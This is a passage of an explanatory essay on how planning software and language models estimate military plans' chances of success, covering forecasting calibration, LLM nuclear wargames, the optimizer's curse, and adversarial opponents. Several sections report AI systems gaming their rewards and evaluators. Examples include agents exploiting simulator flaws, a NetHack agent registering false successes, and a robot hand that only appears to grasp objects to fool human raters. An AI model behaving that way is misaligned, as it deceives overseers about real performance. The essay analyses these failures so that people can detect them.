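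They can also ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. If the model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 attempts, the estimate is 70%. This resembles a Monte Carlo estimate, but the variation comes from how the model chooses its words, not from chance events in the battle. A setting called temperature controls how random the word choice is. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them:

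$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.84$$

The estimate rises from 70% to 84% even though the plan and the enemy have not changed. It approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero.

The third method is to read the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If "yes" has a probability of 42% and "no" has 18%, then "yes" has 70% of their combined total. This method takes only one attempt, but some companies don't give users access to these numbers. The probabilities can also be misleading if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Once it has written an argument that an attack will work, "yes" may have a probability of 99%, even if the model would have reached the opposite conclusion on another attempt.

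None of these methods guarantees calibration, so researchers have to compare the numbers with real outcomes. Better prompts may not help much either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment on 100 questions with models that are now old. The only tested prompt that made a statistically significant difference was written by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and it made the forecasts worse.

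### Forecasting against people

Superforecasters were clearly ahead of language models in 2024. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events, their Brier score was 0.096 (lower is better), according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). The general public scored 0.121, and the best language model scored 0.136 without access to other people's forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the human results combine many people's answers, so they don't show how well a single analyst would do.

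The gap between language models and human forecasters appeared to narrow in 2025. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by its developers, the system's forecasts were indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3. That is better than the 0.149 of a human crowd in one earlier study and worse than the 0.121 in another, but the crowds answered different questions.

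Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. That is better than the superforecasters' 0.096, even though the forecaster needs no knowledge of any particular event.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions in nine fields, among them politics and geopolitics. The models answered as if the date were 1 July 2026 and could search only for information published before then. The best model had a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market price, which combines the judgements of people betting real money.

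On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecast of 50%. This alone is not evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% would also do worse than a 50% forecast on the quarter of questions where the less likely outcome happens. But Wang and colleagues also found avoidable errors. Some models gave unofficial reports more weight than newer official statements, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

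Wang and colleagues measure calibration directly by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. With 287 questions, each band holds about 29 forecasts on average. For 29 forecasts of 70%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so a test of this size can detect severe overconfidence but could easily miss a 10-point error.

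A forecaster can also have a good average score but predict rare events badly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing useful about the common ones has a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who is moderately good on the common events but knows nothing useful about the rare ones scores about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better score, since lower is better, but a headquarters worried about a surprise attack would want the first.

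### Forecasting conflict

Older language models did badly on questions about conflict. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths from armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language news coverage, including Myanmar and Somalia, and was right in 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It was right in 115 but missed all five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were classifying countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting changes within them.

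She also tested a simple statistical formula that used recent deaths and other figures but not the country's name. Its F1 score was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations that got a warning, and 1 is perfect. Warning of escalation every time scored 0.33, the same as GPT-4o.

The comparison favoured the formula, because the language models received only the country and the dates. But when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. The formula still had more relevant data, because it used numbers of deaths and the question was about deaths. The results therefore show that these models used the event counts badly, but not that a language model with the same data would score lower than the formula.

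The models also gave yes-or-no answers, which can't show whether the models were calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives every case a chance of escalation between 5% and 45%. If it had to answer yes or no, it would answer "no" every time, and its F1 score would be 0. A commander could still use the difference between 5% and 45% to decide where to keep a reserve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) reports a similar test, in which GPT-4 had to choose one of four labels for the next month's trend. Its accuracy ranged from 17% in Somalia to 75% in Sudan. The Sudan result is weak evidence of skill, because the model's other scores there are exactly what it would get by choosing the same label every month. Giving the model retrieved documents did not raise its accuracy in any of the five countries, and in Iran accuracy fell from 47% to 34%.

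### From public questions to military ones

The newer models' good results on public questions depended partly on public information. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the best Brier score was about 0.20 without searching and 0.17 with it. Models that read more pages generally improved more. A planner asking whether a night attack on a particular bridge will succeed won't find news articles or a market price to guide the answer. Armed forces could supply secret reports instead, but the model would then have to handle unconfirmed and conflicting intelligence, which models often got wrong in the mission-analysis test.

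Speed is another difference. The models could make up to 100 searches or other tool calls for each question. A staff with ten minutes to score 300 candidate plans one at a time has two seconds per plan. It could run many copies of the model at once. It could also ask for quick answers without research, but a test of researched forecasts wouldn't show how accurate those answers are.

Many public forecasting questions have a useful history. To estimate whether a country's economic growth will exceed 0.6%, for example, a forecaster can look at decades of earlier figures. The first use of a new weapon, or the first war between two particular armies, has no such record. A model may still reason well from similar cases, but someone has to decide which cases are similar. In 1991 and 2022, experienced officers misjudged how well an enemy or a partner would fight. A language model trained on what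 experts write could repeat their mistakes.

If a model is well calibrated on public questions, that is a good reason to test it on military ones, but the military outcomes it rates 70% likely may not happen 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated on average across many subjects while being overconfident about battles and underconfident about elections.

### Predicting an opponent

War also requires predicting what a particular opponent will do. Researchers have studied this by having language models play wargames. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, according to a summary in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models also reacted strongly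 to how the scenario was framed and did not distinguish meaningfully between kinds of opponent.

Payne objects that such studies usually involve single decisions or very simple rewards, so they can't show how players learn about each other. In his own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

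Payne gave each action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, a number that the models did not see. A major conventional operation was 80, nuclear signalling 125, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. He then used these numbers to measure how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Average miss, in points | Average tendency | Forecasts within 50 points | Opponent's move at least 200 points above forecast |
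|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne considers the models generally accurate, but these averages overstate how well they forecast. More than a quarter of GPT-5.2's forecasts came from one 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went above 125. Forecasting 62 every time in that game would have missed by at most 63 points, without requiring any understanding of the opponent.

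The scale also hides important mistakes. A model that forecast major conventional operations when the opponent turned to nuclear signalling would be only 45 points off, so its forecast would count as within 50 points even though the crisis had become nuclear.

The worst forecasting errors came when a deadline changed an opponent's behaviour. GPT-5.2's average action was 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would choose a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened all-out nuclear attack (850) and won.

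In another, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stay with conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. One of the game's random accidents then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini could not have predicted the accident, but its forecast was already badly wrong.

Claude had the most accurate forecasts on average, yet it lost all three games it played against GPT-5.2 with a deadline. A planner relying on its average accuracy would have been least prepared in the games where a wrong forecast did the most harm. The models also rated their confidence only as high, medium or low, so the study can't show whether enemy moves they called 80% likely would have happened 80% of the time.

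The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, accidents only made actions more extreme, and in one scenario the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but under such rules this is weak evidence of how often real leaders would use them. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in other ways too.

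All the players were language models, so the forecasts show only how well these models predicted each other. Human leaders may be harder or easier to predict. Payne thinks simulations with language models could become a powerful tool for studying crises, but only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. People would need to play the same scenarios for a direct comparison with the models.

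Using these models to play the enemy could also distort a plan's estimated chance of success. The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. If a plan depends on the enemy giving in, a simulation with an opponent that never concedes could put the plan's chance of success at zero, even if the plan was good.

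## Why does the top-scoring plan tend to do worse than its score?

Whether a planning program gets its estimates from a combat model or a language model, some will be too high and others too low. The program recommends the plan with the highest estimate, and a plan is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. The recommended plan therefore tends to do worse than its estimate, even if the estimates for all the plans are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

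### The argument in symbols

Let *μ* be a plan's true chance of success, which is the chance an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, and let *V* be the program's estimate of it. We assume the estimates are unbiased, so each plan's errors average zero over many repetitions. The plan with the highest estimate is *t*, and the plan that is truly best is *b*, which may be the same plan.

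Plan *t* has the highest estimate, so its *V* is at least as high as that of *b*. Plan *b* is truly best, so its *μ* is at least as high as that of *t*. Together, these give

$$V_t - \mu_t \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left side is the amount by which the program overestimates the plan it recommends. The right side is the amount by which it overestimates the best plan. The program's errors have no effect on which plan is truly best, so the right side averages zero. The left side must therefore average zero or more:

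$$E[V_t] \;\ge\; E[\mu_t]$$

The average shortfall is above zero if the errors sometimes put another plan ahead of the best one. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution, and it applies to points totals as well as probabilities. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) links the same bias to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches accidental features of its training data and then does worse on new data.

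### How the overestimate grows

Suppose every plan a program generates has a 50% chance of success, and the program tests each one in 25 simulated battles. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, because of luck. The table shows what happens as the program compares more plans, if the errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the top plan | Chance that at least one estimate is above 70% |
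|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 21% |
| 100 | 75% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 82% | Over 99% |

The top plan's real chance is 50% in every row, so generating more plans raises its estimated chance but not its real one. If a commander will attack only when the estimate is above 70%, a staff with 10 plans will usually advise waiting, while a staff with 100 will usually advise attacking. Two of the DASH-2 tools generated about 300 options per problem. With that many, the top estimate would average 79%.

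The 10-point error is an illustration, and a real tool's errors could be smaller or much larger. The overestimate is proportional to the size of the errors, so with 5-point errors the top-scoring plan of 1,000 would have an estimate of 66% on average.

Tree search can cause the same problem within a single plan. If a plan contains three successive decisions with two options each, the program compares eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally good and their estimates have independent 10-point errors, the program overestimates the one it selects by about 14 points on average.

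### When some plans are better than others

The overestimate is smaller if the plans differ in quality, because the program is then more likely to pick the best one. With three equally good plans and 10-point errors, the average overestimate is 8.5 points. If the plans' true chances of success are 40%, 50% and 60%, the program picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by an average of 5.4 points. The original paper gave this last figure as 2.2 points, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation.

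A larger search can also find better plans. Suppose the plans' true chances of success vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. On average, the top-scoring plan out of 10 then has an estimated chance of 72% and a true chance of 61%. With 100 plans, the averages are 85% and 68%. The extra 90 plans raise the true chance by about 7 points, which could be well worth the computing time, but raise the estimate by about twice as much.

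Despite the optimizer's curse, the plan with the highest estimate is the best choice if the errors are equally large for every plan.

### Errors that plans share

These calculations assume that the plans' errors are independent, but plans tested in the same simulation share many assumptions. A simulation that makes the enemy's artillery too weak might add 15 percentage points to every estimate. The ranking would stay the same, and comparing more plans wouldn't reveal the mistake.

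Shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Suppose two plans each have a 50% chance of success, and each estimate is either 40% or 60%. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 60% three-quarters of the time, so the higher estimate averages 55%. If both estimates always err in the same direction, it averages 50%. But that average is taken over many separate analyses, and a staff that keeps using a simulation in which enemy artillery is too weak gets an overestimate every time.

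In a large search, the more similar two plans are, the more their scoring errors overlap. Two placements that differ by one platoon will usually lead to almost the same battle, so the scores of the 4,500 plans in the Swedish program contain far fewer than 4,500 independent errors.

With 2,500 runs per plan instead of 25, the standard deviation of the errors from luck falls to 1 point, and the highest estimate among 1,000 equally good plans averages 53% instead of 82%. But a simulation can also be wrong in ways that vary between plans. For example, it might make night attacks succeed too often or let vehicles cross a marsh too quickly. If such errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will still average 82%, however many runs each plan gets.

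### Plans that exploit a flaw in the simulator

A search can also find a plan that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a simulator might be exactly right about 999 of 1,000 plans, none of which has more than a 90% chance of success. The remaining plan sends tanks across a gorge that the map wrongly shows as flat ground, so the simulator estimates a 95% chance of success when the true chance is zero. The average error across all 1,000 plans is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the program recommends the impossible plan every time because it has the highest score. Analysts who checked 50 plans at random would miss it 95% of the time.

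*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to train "artificial commanders" for simulated battles. In early experiments, one of these commanders learned to exploit a flaw that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The researchers warn that people often miss such behaviour during training and discover it only when they carefully examine what the program has learned.

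An exploit can't be identified from the score alone, because good tactics also raise the score. In OpSim, a military simulator, another of the laboratory's trained commanders lost an average of about 0.4 friendly units per battle, while a commander that followed expert-written rules lost about 4. The researchers looked at how the trained commander fought and found that it engaged the enemy only with its strongest units, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and protected the rest. An officer could recognize that as a real tactic, although its success in the simulator doesn't prove that it would work in battle.

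Researchers have documented many exploits in games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them told first-hand by the scientists involved. In one, programs were being trained to command small groups of units in StarCraft II. They learned to move their units out of the area where they controlled them, and the game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought the battle for them. The programs' rewards kept rising, so the researchers thought the training was going well.

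In another case, the exploit produced a false success rate. A program playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, who is several levels down, and was recorded as succeeding in 40% of its attempts. It had actually stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters seem to change shape at random. The software recorded a success whenever a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle.

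Earlier programs had not found this trick. The researchers suspect theirs did because it explored the game better. If they are right, a simulator that has worked well with a weak search may still have flaws that a stronger search will exploit.

A fast imitation of a simulator can have flaws that the simulator doesn't. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program inside a neural network that imitated the game Doom. The program found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which would not work in the real game. A developer who trained a network to imitate a slow combat model in order to score plans faster would face the same risk.

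These accounts can't show how often exploits occur, because the collection consists of striking cases. Many also come from programs that practised over a huge number of games. A language model that drafts ten plans has far fewer chances to find a flaw than a program that tests thousands of variations and builds on the highest-scoring ones.

Developers can use exploits to improve a simulator, as Goecks and colleagues point out, but fixing one flaw may leave others. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders first won by running away forever, so the researchers enclosed the playing area. Both sides later learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics, with the seekers riding on top of boxes and the hiders pushing ramps out through the walls.

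### Shrinking the estimates

One way to correct an overestimate is to move it towards the usual result for plans of that kind, a method known as shrinkage. Analysts first need a prior, which is their estimate of how the true chances vary before they see any scores. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and the errors have standard deviation *σ*, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

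If true chances have a mean of 50% and a spread of 10 points, and the errors in the scores also have a spread of 10 points, the fraction is 10²/(10² + 10²), or one half. The staff should then read a score of 80% as 50% + ½ × 30%, or 65%.

With the right prior, Bayesian shrinkage removes the average overestimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested the method on 10,000 simulated experiments, selecting those with high enough results. The uncorrected estimates for the selected experiments were too high on average, and the corrected ones were not.

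Shrinkage can also improve the choice of plan when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose one plan scores 80% with a 10-point error, and another scores 72% with a 3-point error because it uses well-understood tactics. With the same prior, the corrected estimates are 65% and 70%, so the second plan now ranks higher.

Choosing the prior is hard. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities would come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, caution that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when analysts report only selected results. If the mission is so difficult that plans for it average a 30% chance of success, the staff should read the score of 80% as 55% instead of 65%. A company can base its prior on many earlier experiments, but a headquarters rarely has records of enough similar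 operations.

Analysts can instead estimate the prior from the scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this type of method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and that a similar paper did so a year later. If the scores have a standard deviation of 14 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the true chances must have a standard deviation of about 10, because 14² is roughly 10² + 10².

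This works only if the analysts know how large the errors are, including those from mistakes in the simulation. With 2,500 runs per plan, luck accounts for only about 1 point of error. Analysts who counted only that error would treat almost all the variation in the scores as real and leave the 80% almost unchanged, even if the simulation's mistakes meant they should lower it to 65%.

Shrinkage is also a poor defence against exploits. With the same prior and 10-point errors, it would lower the score of the impossible plan across the gorge from 95% to about 73%, but the plan would still rank first.

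### Testing the finalists again

A staff can also test the leading plans again. If the best of 1,000 equally good plans scored 82% in 25 runs by luck, a new set of runs will give an estimate close to 50%. The staff should report only the new result, because it used the old one to select the plan. If it retests 20 finalists 1,000 times each and again picks the highest, the winning score will again be too high, but only by about 3 points on average.

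When new runs are too expensive, analysts can split the existing ones. They use one part to choose a plan and the other to estimate its chance of success, then swap the parts and average the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that this method, called cross-fitting, performed best when the options were similar, which is also when the optimizer's curse is worst.

The staff needs a separate model to find mistakes in the simulation itself. Suppose the first model overrates a plan by 32 points. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it will, on average, score the plan correctly. If the two models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the second model will still overrate the plan by about 16 points on average.

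Independent combat models may be hard to find. Schubert and colleagues write that their method of valuing units and calculating losses mirrors one that a NATO research group used earlier with a German defence planning office. A second model based on the same method could repeat many of the first one's errors, even if different people wrote the software.

The staff should also keep the second model out of the search. If the program generates new plans whenever the second model rejects one, it will eventually find a plan that scores well because of flaws in both models.

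Officers watching a replay of the simulated battle would easily spot tanks driving across a gorge, but they might miss subtler errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained by judging short videos of it trying to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

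### Reporting near-ties

When several plans have similar scores, the program can show them all instead of only the top one. For example, if two plans score 80% and 78%, with independent 10-point errors and the same prior as before, their corrected estimates are 65% and 64%, and the first plan has only a 54% chance of being better. A commander who chooses the second because it uses less fuel gives up about one percentage point in estimated chance of success.

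A list of near-ties is less useful if all the plans depend on the same assumption. In the Swedish test with seven platoons, the 14 placements in the highest-ranked group put an average of 4.6 armoured infantry platoons in box 12. If the loss tables overrate the defence there, they overrate most or all of those plans. For a real alternative, the commander needs a plan that relies on a different fight, even if it scores a few points lower.

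## What happens to the estimate when the enemy responds or deceives?

A staff can retest its best plan with new runs and a second combat model and still get a misleading answer if every test uses the same enemy plan. The estimate *P*(*S* | *a*, *s*, *e*) holds for one enemy behaviour, *e*, but a real enemy chooses *e* partly by guessing *a*. The Swedish program and COA-GPT's test battles both fix the enemy's behaviour in advance, as is common. *Course of Action Simulation Analysis* (Hanna, Reaper and colleagues, 2005) reported that wargames of the time typically ran a scripted sequence of enemy events, whatever the friendly side did.

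### Attacking north or south

Suppose a commander can attack a town from the north or the south, and the enemy has enough troops to guard only one side. A combat model gives these chances of success:

| | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 30% | 90% |
| Attack south | 70% | 20% |

The intelligence staff thinks the enemy is 70% likely to guard the south. The northern attack then has a 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% chance of success, and the southern attack has 35%. A program that picks the option with the highest probability recommends the northern attack and reports 72%.

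That figure is right if the enemy has his own reasons for guarding the south, such as protecting a depot, and doesn't expect the northern attack. If he foresees it, he will guard the north, and the attack will succeed only 30% of the time. The estimate would then be 42 percentage points too high, even if the combat model were perfect.

The enemy's best response to a northern attack, meaning the action that helps him most given what the other side does, is to guard the north. The commander could anticipate this and attack south, with a 70% chance of success. The enemy could anticipate that and guard the south, which cuts the chance to 20%. Attacking north would then succeed 90% of the time, unless the enemy anticipated that too and went back to guarding the north. Whichever side the commander chooses, an enemy who works it out can hold the chance of success to 30% or less.

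Always choosing the option with the top score makes the choice easier for an enemy to predict. If he has similar maps, a fair idea of the friendly forces and a copy of the program, he can run it himself to see what it recommends. Without a copy, he can still learn from past operations which options tend to score well, such as short routes or attacks on weak flanks. Human staffs have habits too, but some programs always give the same answer for the same inputs.

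### Choosing at random

The commander can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If he attacks north with probability *p*, his chance of success is

$$0.3p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$$

when the enemy guards the north, and

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

when the enemy guards the south. The two are equal when *p* is 5/11, or about 45%, and the chance of success is then about 52% whatever the enemy does. With any other value of *p*, the enemy can do better by guarding one side. If *p* is one half, for example, guarding the north holds the chance to 50%.

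The enemy can make the same calculation. If he guards the north with probability 7/11, the attack has a 52% chance of success from either direction. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

Randomizing guarantees a 52% chance of success, but attacking north succeeds 72% of the time if the intelligence staff is right and the enemy suspects nothing. Let *r* be the chance that the enemy discovers the northern plan in time to guard against it. The plan's chance of success is then 0.72 − 0.42*r*, which stays above 52% until *r* reaches about 48%. A commander who can keep a secret and has good evidence about the enemy should therefore attack north. The case for attacking north is weaker if the enemy may have the same software.

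Randomizing still requires secrecy. If the enemy sees the troops forming up and moves his own in time, the attack has a 30% chance of success in the north and a 20% chance in the south, for an average of about 25%.

Randomizing lowers the estimated probability of success least when several plans have nearly equal scores. Choosing among them at random lowers it by a percentage point or two, and makes the enemy's task harder if stopping each plan takes a different defence. It helps little if the same defence would stop them all.

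### How programs model an enemy who responds

The oldest method is minimax search. For each friendly plan, the program finds the enemy reply that does the most damage, then picks the plan with the best worst case. In the town example, it picks north and reports a 30% chance of success. This method suits chess, where each player sees the other's move before replying. When both sides must commit without seeing the other's choice, the 30% estimate is too low, because the commander could guarantee a 52% chance by randomizing the choice of plan.

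The designers of CADET considered game-theoretic methods and rejected them. Kott and colleagues explain that these methods generate their own strategy, while CADET had to follow the commander's. The methods they considered also worked best for movement and shooting, but a staff plans much more than that, including coordination between units.

Another method is self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. If each new version learned only to beat the previous one, the strategies in the town game would cycle forever. In an idealized form of self-play, each side responds to the opponent's average behaviour over all past games, and those averages approach 5/11 and 7/11. Real programs only approximate this ideal.

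A program can also build a list of enemy plans by repeatedly adding best responses. In the town game, it might start with a northern attack and an enemy who guards the south, which gives an estimate of 90%. The enemy's best response is to guard the north, so the program adds that, and the estimate falls to 30%. It then adds the friendly side's best response, attacking south, and solves the whole table to get 52%. It stops when neither side has a better response.

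The result covers only the actions the program can generate. Suppose the enemy could also hold a mobile reserve between the two roads, which would limit either attack to a 45% chance of success. Adding that option to the program lowers the guaranteed chance from 52% to 45%.

An enemy can also take options away. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes tests of self-play programs in small poker games and other settings, in which an adversary could block some of a program's actions. Blocking well-chosen actions hurt the programs more than blocking random ones. In one family of poker games, it did 2.2 times as much harm in a version with 50 possible situations and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. More training did not help the programs recover. Card games are very different from battles, but an enemy who demolishes the one bridge a plan needs is also removing an option.

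Some software for defending computer networks already calculates mixed strategies. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes a program called G-CTR that maps possible attack routes from a language model's working text. In one example, it splits the defence between two points, with 67.4% at one and 32.6% at the other, and calculates that the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is about 3.5%. This estimate allows for an opponent who responds, but it would be too low if the map left out a route that an attacker could use.

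For naval planning, the idea is at an earlier stage. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) presents conceptual designs for software that would predict the success of different options and account for second- and third-order effects.

### RAID's predictions of a live enemy

From 2004 to 2008, DARPA ran the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) program to test whether software could predict what a human opponent would do. One part of the software predicted enemy movements and suggested movements for friendly forces. Another looked for deception.

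*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005 that used simulated street battles inspired by real ones in Mogadishu, Najaf and Fallujah. The friendly side had 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles. Five experienced wargamers commanded the enemy's 20 three-person teams and could use any tactics they liked. In a typical battle, the friendly side had to protect four buildings, and the enemy could attack all of them or concentrate on one or two.

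Each friendly commander fought the same battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The game stopped every 15 minutes so the commander could receive new predictions for the next half hour. The enemy players did not know which kind of help the commander had, and said afterwards they could not tell.

On average, RAID's errors in predicting where enemy teams would go were about half as large as the staff's. In some games it predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 teams to within one building.

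RAID's effect on the battles was less clear. Ownby and Kott scored each game on progress towards the objective, enemy losses and friendly losses, combined into a points total rather than a probability of success. The commander scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 pairs about 24% of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the commander averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of this difference at 81%, below the usual standard of 95%.

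The results suggest that RAID was about as useful as four experienced people. That would be valuable, because commanders at this level don't normally have a staff to help them during a battle. But the commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the experiments don't show how often they would have chosen to.

Both sides also knew the exact position of every unit, which made prediction much easier than in a real battle. Even so, RAID identified only four of the enemy's nine feints and the staff identified three, a difference too small to mean much.

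In later RAID experiments, described in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016), each side started the battle with information on only about 20–25% of the opposing force. RAID and the human staffs had to estimate where the rest were. By the researchers' measure, 60% of RAID's estimates were accurate to within 76 metres, while 60% of the staffs' estimates were accurate to within 115 metres.

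The researchers measured these distances by drawing a circle around each estimated position and enlarging the circles until they contained half of the enemy's real positions. An estimate could therefore score well by locating ten of 20 teams, even if the other ten were waiting in ambush elsewhere. Kott and Milks acknowledge that a threshold of 60% instead of half could lead to significantly different conclusions. Some of the gap may also exist because the staffs recorded new estimates only about every 15 minutes, while RAID's log gave positions for every minute.

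Kott and Milks explain that no single accuracy figure can describe such a system, because its error depends on the enemy's skill at deception as well as on the software. A system that passes a test against one enemy may fail against another that is better at deception. They therefore compared RAID with people who had the same information. This is a fair way to decide which is better, but it won't show when the same trick fools both.

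Kott and Milks cite public reports that the U.S. Army was adopting RAID by 2008. The Army had tried the software in exercises with real troops at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, but Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for those exercises.

### Strong Go programs that lost to weak opponents

RAID's opponents did not know its methods and had no chance to practise against it. Experiments with the board game Go show what can happen when an opponent has that chance. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. At its usual settings, the program KataGo plays far better than any human professional.

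In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, called adversarial policies, to beat the Go program KataGo by making it blunder. The attacking program trained by playing repeatedly against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weaker ones. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

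The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

They trained a second attacker against the patched version. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

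KataGo beats professionals and both attackers beat KataGo, yet human amateurs beat both attackers. A program's results against strong players therefore don't show how it will do against an opponent trained to exploit it.

KataGo also estimates its probability of winning, which it learned to do from the results of games against itself. In games it lost to the ring attack, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the attacker captured the ring.

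A routine calibration test could miss this weakness. Suppose forecasts of 99% come true 99% of the time against ordinary players but only 3% of the time against the ring attack. If one opponent in 100 uses the attack, about 98% of the forecasts still come true overall. A wartime enemy who knew of such a weakness would use it whenever he could.

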